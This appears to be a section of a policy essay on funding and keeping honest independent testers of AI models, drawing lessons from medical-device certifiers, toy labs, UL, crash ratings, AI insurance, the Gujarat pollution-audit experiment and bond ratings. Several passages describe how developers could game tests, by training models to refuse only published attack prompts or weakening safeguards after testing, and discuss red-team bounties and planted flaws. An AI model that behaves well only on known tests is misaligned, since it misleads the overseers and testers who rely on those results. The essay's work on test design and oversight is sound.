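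In December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the device laws that would replace recertification with periodic reviews of existing certificates. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) supports this change as more targeted oversight. The revision would also move some products, including reusable surgical instruments and some software, into lower risk classes that don't need a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The Commission also wants more money for supervising the notified bodies.

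These changes would shorten the queues, but ending recertification would also remove a regular occasion for certifiers to reconsider whether a device deserves its certificate. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU. The Commission has already adopted separate rules that set time limits for certifiers and define when the clock stops (Eglovitch, 2026, *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*). They apply from 25 February 2027.

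An AI law could easily repeat the mistake of making certificates compulsory before there were enough certifiers. AI has far fewer specialist testers than Europe has notified bodies, and if the testers can't keep up, lawmakers will be under pressure to postpone or weaken the requirement.

### The American alternative

In the United States, the FDA reviews risky devices itself and charges the maker a fee, as it does for drugs. Most devices that need review take a route known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The most dangerous devices need a full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* gives these rates for the year that began in October 2026:

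| Application | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo (a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device) | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Full premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 |

Small businesses pay a quarter of the standard rate. In fiscal year 2025, 51% of companies submitting a 510(k) qualified for the lower rate, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Most makers also pay $13,785 a year to register each site.

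Public review can be slow. MedTech Dive reports that full approvals took an average of nearly 599 days in the first half of 2026, up from about 402 the year before, though a few very slow cases account for much of the rise.

Since 1997, US law has also allowed a system closer to Europe's. The maker of an eligible device can hire an FDA-accredited private reviewer, and then owes the FDA no application fee. The reviewer examines the 510(k) and recommends a decision, and the FDA is supposed to make the final decision within 30 days. Congress excluded the highest-risk devices and permanent implants, so neither PIP's implants nor the fictitious hip could have gone through this programme.

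FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* covers applications from October 2022 to March 2026. Private reviewers submitted 233 files that have since been closed, and they recommended clearance every time. The FDA cleared 203 and refused 9, and makers withdrew most of the rest. The reviewers' perfect record has a partly innocent explanation. They let makers fix problems before sending the file, and a hopeless application may never reach the FDA. Still, paid reviewers had recommended all nine of the devices that the FDA refused. In Europe, the certifier's decision would normally have been the last check before sale.

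The programme doesn't save much time. For applications from fiscal year 2025, an average of 141 days passed between the reviewer receiving the file and the FDA's decision. The average for all 510(k) clearances in 2026 was 151 days, according to *FDA 510(k) Clearances*, an unofficial database. The privately reviewed devices are simpler, so private review itself may save even less time. Its 2026 average was lower, at 106 days, but 15 of that year's 43 applications were still pending and will probably raise it.

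Few makers use the programme. In fiscal year 2025 it handled 67 applications, while the FDA received 4,151 510(k)s in total. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) traces a decline in the programme's share from 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% in 2020. It attributes part of the decline to poor reviews that the FDA had to repeat. In 2021 the FDA withdrew accreditation from a reviewer that had misrepresented who signed off its reviews. The paper nevertheless argues for expanding the programme, with better training and a guaranteed flow of simple devices, so that FDA staff can concentrate on harder ones.

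The fee discount probably also makes private review less attractive. A small company that hires a reviewer avoids an FDA fee of only $7,163 but has to pay the reviewer.

### What the EU AI Act borrows

The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies, but under Article 43 most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

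| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other stand-alone uses, such as hiring, education and border control | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | A notified body, where the law on that product requires one | 2 August 2028 |

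For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants can certify itself, regardless of how many people the software rejects. A company that sells face recognition can do the same only if suitable standards exist and it follows them in full. According to the European Parliament, the delay was partly to allow time to get those standards ready. If they are late again, more biometric developers will need a notified body. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which should reduce the number of products in the last row. General-purpose models, including frontier models, have separate duties under the Act and don't go to notified bodies.

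Cost estimates for these assessments are old and rough. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected verification to cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. Medical device fees suggest that the verification estimate is too low wherever a notified body is involved. At BSI's rates, €7,500 would pay for less than two days of reading the technical file, and BSI normally needs at least four days.

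## Consumer products: makers, insurers and governments pay for tests

American toy makers hire their own testers, as European medical device makers do, but have far more to choose from. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates toys and household goods in the United States, had accepted 702 laboratories by September 2025, while the EU has 53 notified bodies for medical devices. For other consumer products, someone other than the maker pays. Car insurers fund crash tests, and magazine subscribers fund washing machine tests.

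The result of a test also depends on who picks the sample, because a maker that chooses its own can send a good one.

| Product and test | Who pays | Who picks the sample | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's products: required safety tests | The maker or importer | The maker or importer | Before sale |
| Electrical goods: Underwriters Laboratories | Insurers at first, makers since about 1916 | The maker, with later factory inspections | Usually before sale |
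| Cars: government checks | Taxpayers | The government, which buys the cars | After sale begins |
| Cars: insurers' crash ratings | Car insurers | The insurers' institute | Usually after sale begins |
| Many products: consumer magazines | Subscribers | The magazine, which shops like a customer | After sale begins |

### Children's products

A company must send samples of a painted wooden train to an accepted laboratory before selling it in the United States. The laboratory checks for hazards such as lead in the paint and parts that could choke a toddler. The company chooses the laboratory and pays for the tests, and it issues a certificate if the train passes. The U.S. Code's *Product certification and labeling* requires the samples to be the product itself or match it in every way that matters.

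The company also picks the samples for later, periodic tests. Congress originally called for random samples, but in 2011 it changed "random" to "representative". *Amendment to Regulation on Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (Kim and House, 2012) explains that the CPSC took this to mean the maker needs positive grounds for thinking that the untested units are like the tested ones. For bicycle handlebars, the same grade of steel and the same dimensions would be enough. One commenter wanted to accept any sample that the maker didn't know to be different, but the CPSC refused because not knowing of a difference is no evidence that two things are alike. An AI law could likewise make the developer give positive grounds for thinking that the model it gave the testers behaves like the one it sells.

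A toy company may use its own laboratory only if the CPSC approves it as "firewalled". According to CPSC's *Lab Accreditation*, the commission must find that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must shield its results from the parent company, tell the CPSC immediately if anyone tries to influence or hide them, and let staff report pressure in confidence. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, adds that CPSC staff look for links between the laboratory and products that broke the rules. The commissioners then vote on the application. Of the 702 laboratories, 37 are firewalled, 59 belong to governments and 606 are independent.

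The CPSC doesn't run that analysis on independent laboratories, although they depend on makers for their fees. In 2022 it withdrew approval from two of them, one for issuing false test reports and the other for putting a different laboratory's address and emblem on hundreds of reports. In January 2026 it withdrew approval from four laboratories in China for failings that included falsified reports and hiding the loss of their accreditation (CPSC, 2026). It had earlier removed another, Shenzhen LCS, citing evidence of what it called undue influence or other interference by a manufacturer.

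The CPSC learns of most of these problems by chance. GAO found that 19 of the commission's 21 investigations of laboratories between 2014 and August 2025 began with information from outsiders. An AI regulator could do better by recording from the start which tester passed each model and what serious flaws turned up after release. But there are so few testers and models that it might take years to tell whether a tester was weak or just unlucky.

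The best public cost figures come from companies that commented on CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, a staff report from 2021. A maker of wooden toys with about 1,000 products had expected to pay $1 million for each round of tests. It cut this to about $50,000 by having shared parts and materials tested once instead of testing every finished toy. For a toy that sold fewer than 100 units a year, the cost fell from $2,000 to $200 or less. An importer couldn't make similar savings on a handmade German doll. Testing would have cost at least $2,350, or $23.50 per doll on sales of 100, so the doll wasn't worth importing.

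A test costs about the same however many units the company sells, so it takes a larger share of a small maker's revenue. CPSC staff treat a cost above 1% of revenue as significant. By that measure, even a $200 annual test is significant for a $25 toy unless the maker sells at least 800 a year.

Congress gave the smallest firms some relief. According to the CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions* for small-batch makers, a company qualifies for 2026 if its 2025 revenue was no more than $1,480,296, and the relief covers products made in quantities of up to 7,500 a year. For some rules, the company can test the product itself, use a laboratory that the CPSC hasn't accepted, or rely on a supplier's written assurance. It still needs an accepted laboratory for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint, unsafe cribs and small parts. The importer of the German doll couldn't use the exemption but sold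 too few dolls to spread the cost of testing. Relief for small AI developers could likewise exclude the most serious dangers.

Toy recalls fell from 172 in 2008 to 12 in fiscal year 2019. Testing may have contributed, but the 2008 law also tightened the limits on lead, and the number of recalls depends on how hard the regulator looks. CPSC staff found no sign that testing costs had concentrated the market, since more than 95% of firms were still small. But that share could stay high even if many small firms left and new ones replaced them, and several suppliers told the agency that small makers of custom cribs had left the market. The wooden-toy company had also dropped many low-volume designs because of testing costs, not safety problems.

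Retailers add to the cost of testing. The Toy Association's *Comments to CPSC on Reducing Regulatory Burdens for Toys*, from 2017, describes a toy tested six times a year because two retailers, one with a Canadian branch, each wanted new tests every six months. One retailer insisted on a different laboratory. Another company paid over $1,000 to repeat a test after a retailer rejected a report that was 11 days old. The CPSC can't make retailers accept existing reports. If every bank and hospital demanded its own red team, AI developers would also have to pay for repeated tests, at a much higher cost.

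CPSC investigators at 23 US ports also check some imports, screening toys with handheld devices and sending suspicious ones to the agency's laboratory. They carried out about 66,000 examinations in fiscal year 2024, when 140 million shipments of children's products entered the country. Even if every examination had been of a children's product, they would have checked about one shipment in 2,100. They mostly choose shipments that look risky, which catches more bad products than picking at random would but can't show what share of all toys would fail.

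### Electrical goods and the insurers' laboratory

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with a fire risk that insurers couldn't judge. The organisers of the 1893 world's fair in Chicago had run miles of new electrical wiring through buildings covered in flammable jute and plaster. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), UL's authorised history, insurers considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. They brought in William Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, and wrote the policies partly because of his inspections. Merrill then set up a testing laboratory with backing from fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers.

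Underwriters Laboratories (UL) started with $350 of equipment and ran 75 tests in its first year, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Insurers needed to know which sockets and wires were likely to start fires, and sharing a laboratory meant that each didn't have to find out alone. Makers paid testing fees, and 22 years after the laboratory opened, these covered its costs and the insurers stopped supporting it directly. By then a UL label was probably worth enough to makers that insurers no longer had to fund the testing.

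UL still rejected products after it came to depend on makers' fees. Electric irons went on sale in 1912 and often started fires, but UL didn't list one until 1926, about ten years after the insurers' support ended. Unlisted irons were very popular in the meantime, though. Withholding a label protects people only if somebody refuses to buy, stock or install products without it.

Today, much of that pressure comes from workplaces and building inspectors. UL can't approve a product for use, but bodies that can, such as local inspectors and the federal workplace safety agency, often require a test by UL or a similar laboratory first. Many retailers also want a recognised safety mark, partly to protect themselves if a product catches fire. A government could create demand for AI testing in the same way, by requiring hospitals and public agencies to use only models that an accepted tester has examined.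 That would give developers a reason to pay for testing even if they didn't need a licence to release a model, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using untested models.

UL also limited the maker's control over the sample. In 1905 it began regular inspections at a fire-extinguisher factory to check that the extinguishers coming off the line were as good as the one that had passed. It later extended these inspections to all the consumer products it listed. Around 2005, a test often cost several thousand dollars per product and usually took about six months.

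### Cars: a government check and an insurers' rating

US carmakers run their own crash tests and certify that a new model meets federal standards, without needing outside approval before they sell it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys some cars from dealers and tests them at taxpayers' expense. A maker can't prepare a special car for these tests because it doesn't know which one the agency will buy. If the car fails, the maker may have to recall every one it has sold.

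The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) runs a second set of tests. Car insurers fund it and benefit from its work, because safer cars lead to smaller injury claims. The IIHS also buys most of its test cars from dealers, and it publishes ratings of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It can't keep a car off the market, so its influence depends on buyers reading the ratings and makers wanting good ones.

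Ratings seem to predict deaths. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) compared cars that all had side airbags. In left-side crashes, drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The difference was much smaller for a newer test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that, compared with drivers of cars rated poor, drivers were 12% less likely to die in cars rated good and 11% less likely in cars rated acceptable. The 5% difference for cars rated marginal wasn't statistically significant. One likely reason for the smaller differences is that this study counted deaths in all frontal crashes, while the test imitates only one kind.

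The IIHS did these studies of its own ratings, so independent confirmation would be useful. The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, but not for every difference between drivers. For example, people who choose a highly rated car may also be more likely to wear a seat belt, which would make the rating look better than it is.

The evidence that ratings changed car design is less formal but fairly convincing. By 2012, virtually all cars earned good ratings in the Institute's older frontal test, yet people were still dying in frontal crashes, so the Institute added the harder test (IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023). *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* also credits the side test with improving designs. On most of that test's measures, at least three-quarters of the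 cars studied now reach the level for a good rating.

Makers can also design for the test alone. When the newer test covered only the driver's side, some strengthened that side and left the passenger's side weaker, so the IIHS had to add a passenger-side test in 2017. AI developers could similarly train a model to refuse a published set of attack prompts while similar ones still work, so an AI rating would need new attacks for each round.

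### Magazines that buy in shops

A consumer magazine can test a product without the maker's cooperation. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, buys what it tests at retail and takes no advertising, so a maker can't supply a better sample or cancel an advertising contract after a bad review. Readers pay for much of the work through subscriptions. The maker also has no say over publication, which makes this the most independent arrangement in the table.

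Magazine tests happen only after release, because a magazine can't buy a product until it is in the shops. The first customers therefore take the risk, and a bad review helps only people who haven't bought yet. That is usually tolerable for a toaster, because the maker can recall it, but a developer can't recall an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Adversarial testing would also be hard to fund through subscriptions. If a magazine spent $10 of each subscription on AI testing, it would need about 430,000 subscribers to fund one test at the high estimate of $4.3 million. Like other buyers, subscribers would probably care most about dangers to themselves, and many people who benefit would read the results for free.

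### Insurers as payers for AI tests

Several companies are trying to repeat UL's history with AI. The best known is the start-up AIUC, whose standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents. A company that meets the standard can get insurance for what its agents do. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," though carmakers also run many crash tests of their own.

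In February 2026, the voice company ElevenLabs became the first to get such a policy. Certification puts a system through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The certification firm LRQA, an AIUC partner, says certified companies undergo thousands more every quarter. Quarterly testing suits software that changes often, but the number of automated attacks doesn't measure their quality.

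AIUC has several roles that can conflict. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices the insurance, while a separate licensed insurer issues the policy and pays the claims. (Mindgard sells AI security testing.) AIUC's commission on the premiums gives it a reason to certify more customers, though it may also earn a bonus when claims are low, which is a reason to be strict. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and which of its agents to submit, so it has some of the freedom that device makers have with notified bodies.

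These schemes cover products built on AI models, not the release of a frontier model. Unlike car insurers, the insurers in these schemes are not the main payers. Insurance gives the customer a reason to get certified, much as it gave makers a reason to want a UL label.

Current policies are probably too small to justify an insurer paying for a full adversarial test of a frontier model. Agent Insured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026), an anonymous and therefore rough guide, lists limits such as $9.25 million and $25 million per risk. It also reports that the largest general insurers are filing to exclude AI from their policies. Suppose an insurer has sold one $25 million policy, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the model leads to a claim for the full amount. A test certain to prevent that claim would save the insurer $250,000 on average, less than the low estimate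 of $364,000 for a test.

If ten of its customers relied on the same model, the test would save the insurer $2.5 million and be well worth buying at that price. But one flaw could then lead to ten claims at once, totaling $250 million. Insurers usually avoid this kind of risk because they rely on most customers not having major losses at the same time. A jointly funded institute like the IIHS would let insurers share the cost of testing, but it would not let them share the losses.

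They also have little data for setting prices. The IIHS can check its ratings against thousands of road deaths a year, but AI insurers have few claims to learn from, and old claims may be a poor guide to new models. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data, according to TBPN Digest (2026). The AI insurance firm Armilla argues that independent tests help insurers distinguish a properly assessed system from one backed only by its maker's word. That is a good reason for insurers to want tests, but they can't learn from a test how often a flaw will lead to a claim, or how large the claim will be.

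For catastrophes, Kvist points to US nuclear power, where the law splits the risk between private insurance and the government. He expects investors to take on some of the larger AI risks through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. The government would remain the insurer of last resort. Taxpayers would then bear the largest losses, so they would have the strongest financial reason to pay for tests of the worst dangers.

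### Checking the version people use

AI regulators could copy the car inspectors fairly cheaply. After a release, a public tester would open ordinary paid accounts without telling the developer, rerun part of the pre-release test and retry the attacks that the developer said it had fixed. This would show whether the public got the safeguards that the pre-release testers saw. One run of the agent benchmarks priced earlier costs about $4,400 per model, and a week of an expert's time at $300 an hour adds $12,000. Testing before release would still be necessary, because testers may have deeper access then and the developer can still hold the model back.

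The regulator should choose at least some of the releases it checks at random, so that no developer can count on avoiding a check. Suppose it checks one release in ten and always spots a weakened safeguard. To deter a developer that could save $3 million by weakening a safeguard after the test, the fine would need to be more than $30 million. Random checks would also give the regulator an unbiased estimate of how often released models differ from tested ones. The CPSC's port checks can't provide such an estimate for toys because they are targeted.

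Buying an AI model for testing is harder than buying a car, because two customers may not get the same thing. A developer can send some prompts to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or use different filters for different customers. The tester would need to use several accounts, spread the work over several days, and have legal protection against having those accounts closed. Models that anyone can download are easier to check, because each copy stays the same until its owner changes it.

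The hardest part is that a developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone, so a test result may be out of date before the tester publishes it. Toy makers have to retest after any material change, which under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) includes a new supplier for one part. But under CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, they need to repeat only the tests that the change affects. That works for toys because makers can tell which tests those are. New paint, for example, can't loosen a wheel. But a small round of extra training meant to improve a model's coding might also weaken its refusals on biology, and nobody can reliably predict which tests it will affect. To keep results current, developers would have to announce every change to the model or its filters, and somebody would have to pay for a short set of core tests each time.

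Public checks also need a steady budget. The CPSC has again requested reduced funding for 2027, at $135 million, according to Product Safety Letter. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that after more than a year of cuts, former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever. The agency has also never reviewed its lead limits, though the law requires a review every five years, and it blames a lack of resources. Random checks of AI models would be easy to cut when budgets are tight, because nobody would see what the cancelled checks would have found.

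## Keeping a paid tester honest

Some of the laboratories that lost the CPSC's approval had falsified their reports. A regulator can punish falsification once it finds out, but it is much harder to catch a tester that does real work and favours its client whenever a result is open to judgement.

### Influence without a bribe

Suppose a testing firm earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer. Near the end of a test, it finds a way to make the new model help with a cyberattack that works one time in five. The firm can call this a serious flaw, which would delay the release, or a minor one. It knows which answer the developer would prefer without being told. If the firm believes the flaw is serious, and saying so makes it 20 percentage points more likely to lose the contract, honesty costs it an expected $800,000 a year.

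A flat fee doesn't remove the pressure to report favourable results. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on its results may still believe that it needs favourable ones to get future work or keep its access to models. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees typically counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. The limit for AI may have to be higher because there are so few frontier developers.

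Like a device maker, a developer can hire the tester with the most lenient reputation. Even a strict tester may write a reassuring report if the developer limits what it tests. If the contract covers only the chatbot, the tester may truthfully report that it found no serious flaws, while the version that can browse the web and run code goes untested. The developer can get a similar result by restricting the tester's access or keeping a say over what is published. Sometimes the public doesn't learn who the tester was.

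### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to reduce this pressure comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, a court order had required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent a report to both the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. No audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

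Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

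| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Repeat measurements for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Second year only: 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

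Engineering colleges that never audited these plants did the repeat measurements, known as back-checks. They arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

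Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors at these plants had reported 93% of readings for particles in boiler smoke as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

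The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. But some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new system placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

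Plants also began to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

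The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, while the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour mainly where the plant expected the regulator to act on them. An AI developer may also ignore an honest report if it faces no consequences for releasing the model anyway.

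### Why the experiment can't isolate payment

Every plant in the new system got all the reforms together, so the experiment can't show what central payment would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts would do little without the others. An auditor that earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Back-checks give weak incentives if plants still choose the auditor, because a reputation for leniency brings in work. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit.

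The evidence on accuracy pay and back-checks is weaker. When accuracy pay began, pollution readings reported by auditors under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while those under the old system hardly changed. Because this is a comparison over time and not a randomised test, something else could have caused the jump. Back-checks seemed to make auditors more accurate at plants under the old system, where they hadn't known that checks were possible.

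An AI fund that copied only the central payment should therefore not expect an 80% drop in false reports. The full package cost about $1,300 more per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. Two years was too short to see whether the engineering colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

### Bond ratings and car inspections

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier, so *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) could compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds.

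While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which looks like the result of pressure from paying customers.

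A more favourable explanation is that a company may share more confidential information with an agency it has hired. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after the agencies began charging issuers, their ratings predicted default better and earlier than ratings paid for by investors. Both explanations could be partly right, since a rating can be better informed and still a little too generous. An AI developer might likewise share more with a tester it chose than with one that a regulator sent. Taking the choice away from developers without giving testers a legal right of access could therefore make the tests more independent but less informed.

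Having a different party pay for testing can also change the direction of the bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean toward ratings that suit their clients' positions. An insurer that pays for an AI test might welcome an unfavorable report that justifies a higher premium.

Competition among testers can raise pass rates, as car inspections in New York State show. The state licenses private garages to test emissions, and drivers choose which garage to visit. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 80 failures.

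A garage has good reason to be lenient, because its customers also bring it profitable repair work, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. Several details suggest that garages were competing on leniency:

- Garages that served only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't pass more of them when competitors were nearby.
- The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to cheat on, but hardly at all in newer ones.
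- New garages, which had to win customers, responded more strongly to nearby competitors than established ones did.

This still doesn't prove that competition caused the leniency, as Bennett and colleagues acknowledge, because garages aren't spread around the state at random.

Like the Gujarat researchers, New York fixed the price of a test, but it let drivers choose the garage. Garages couldn't win customers by charging less, which gave them more reason to compete on leniency. In 2010 the state audited every garage at least once and revoked 66 licences. If AI developers could choose among testers that all charged the same official price, they too might pick the one least likely to fail them.

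### Choosing and paying AI testers

To copy Gujarat's approach, a public body or pooled fund would draw each tester at random from those qualified to test for a particular danger. The developer could object for a stated reason, such as the tester's contract with a rival, but it couldn't keep rejecting testers until it got the one it wanted. If only two organisations can do the work, a random draw offers little protection, and the body or fund would have to rely more on checking the results.

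The same body should set the fee based on the hours that a proper test needs. At $150 an hour, the 1,000 hours of expert attack in the low estimate cost $150,000. A firm that bid $60,000 for that part could pay for only 400 hours unless it covered the rest itself, so the body should be wary of such a bid. Higher fees can also attract more testers. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it could use.

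Gujarat already required auditors to rotate, which is often the first remedy people suggest. Under its three-year limit, auditors still falsely cleared 29% of readings, perhaps because a lenient auditor who had to leave one plant could easily find another. Rotation would also waste knowledge in AI, where a new team has to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex work of this kind. For example, an AI tester could serve for three major releases, after which the developer would have no say in its next assignment. The tester would then have time to learn the systems without needing to please the developer to keep its job.

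### Repeating tests and planting flaws

Back-checks are harder to design for AI than for pollution. A college can measure the same pipe ten days later, but a second red team may find a flaw that the first missed through bad luck rather than dishonesty. The developer would also have to preserve the exact version that the first team tested.

Reading the first team's logs and replaying some of its attacks would be a cheap way to catch invented hours or exaggerated findings, but it would not reveal whether the team had avoided promising attacks. To detect that, a second team needs to make its own attempt. If one test in five got a second attempt at a quarter of the original's cost, the total cost of testing would rise by only 5%. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends having a separate auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access, as one way to check auditors' work.

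Testers could also be checked with a problem whose answer is already known. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by the economist David Rahman for secretly changing something and seeing whether the inspector reports it. In AI, the regulator could ask the developer to weaken a safeguard in the testers' copy. If the testers missed the weakness, the regulator would have some reason to doubt that they would catch an unintended one.

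A single missed flaw would be weak evidence that a tester was careless. Suppose a careful tester finds 70% of planted flaws and a careless one finds 30%. If each faces ten, the careful tester has a 95% chance of finding at least five, while the careless one has a 15% chance. A regulator would therefore make far fewer mistakes by judging testers on ten planted flaws than on one.

The developer would have to build the altered copies, so it might warn a tester it liked. The regulator could reduce that risk by asking for many altered copies and secretly choosing which to use. Planted flaws also need to resemble real ones, or testers will learn to recognise them.

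### Access, reporting and oversight

Even a tester the developer didn't choose depends on the developer for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for agreements that state what auditors may examine and when a developer may restrict their access, with quick independent mediation if the two sides disagree. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count that against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a developer that hides a flaw may look better than one that lets testers find it.

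Testers also need to know whether they have seen everything. The paper suggests sampling logs at random, comparing public documents with private ones, and checking a developer's computing records for undisclosed models. Staff could receive rewards for revealing that their employer withheld something important. The developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests as they happen or train the model on the testers' prompts without permission.

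Sending reports directly to a regulator would stop a developer from burying them, but it wouldn't guarantee they were accurate. Gujarat's auditors had always sent theirs to the regulator, and many were false. The regulator trusted them so little that it reviewed most of them only as a formality. Direct reporting is more useful when the regulator can check the findings and has the staff to act on them.

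A tester could give the full report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. The developer could respond to any errors with a written reply that becomes part of the record. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, with arbitration over disputed redactions. This would let the developer protect trade secrets without deciding alone what counts as one.

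The testers also need oversight. The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects financial auditors. The new board would write standards, inspect finished audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards. To reduce the risk of capture, the board would have several sources of funding and many members from outside both AI and auditing, and more than one government could appoint and remove its members.

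The paper has many contributors from organisations that could gain work from compulsory audits, such as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, although not every contributor endorses every claim. It doesn't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because so little research exists on the alternatives. It called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but the frontier developers still have no pooled fund.

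### Paying for each flaw

Another approach is to pay testers more when they find something wrong. Rehse, Valet and Walter, in *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, divide the work among four parties:

- **The developer** supplies the model and pays for the test.
- **An organiser** recruits the other participants and provides the computer systems they use.
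- **Red teamers** attack the model and earn rewards for making it misbehave.
- **Validators** decide whether each result really counts as misbehaviour, and how harmful it is.

Rewards rise with the harm a flaw could do and with its novelty. For example, a red teamer might earn $50,000 for a new way to make the system help with a biological weapon, $2,000 for a new way to make it produce insults, and nothing for repeating a known trick. Paying for novelty discourages a large group of attackers from trying the same thing. Separate validators are important because red teamers who grade their own work have a reason to exaggerate.

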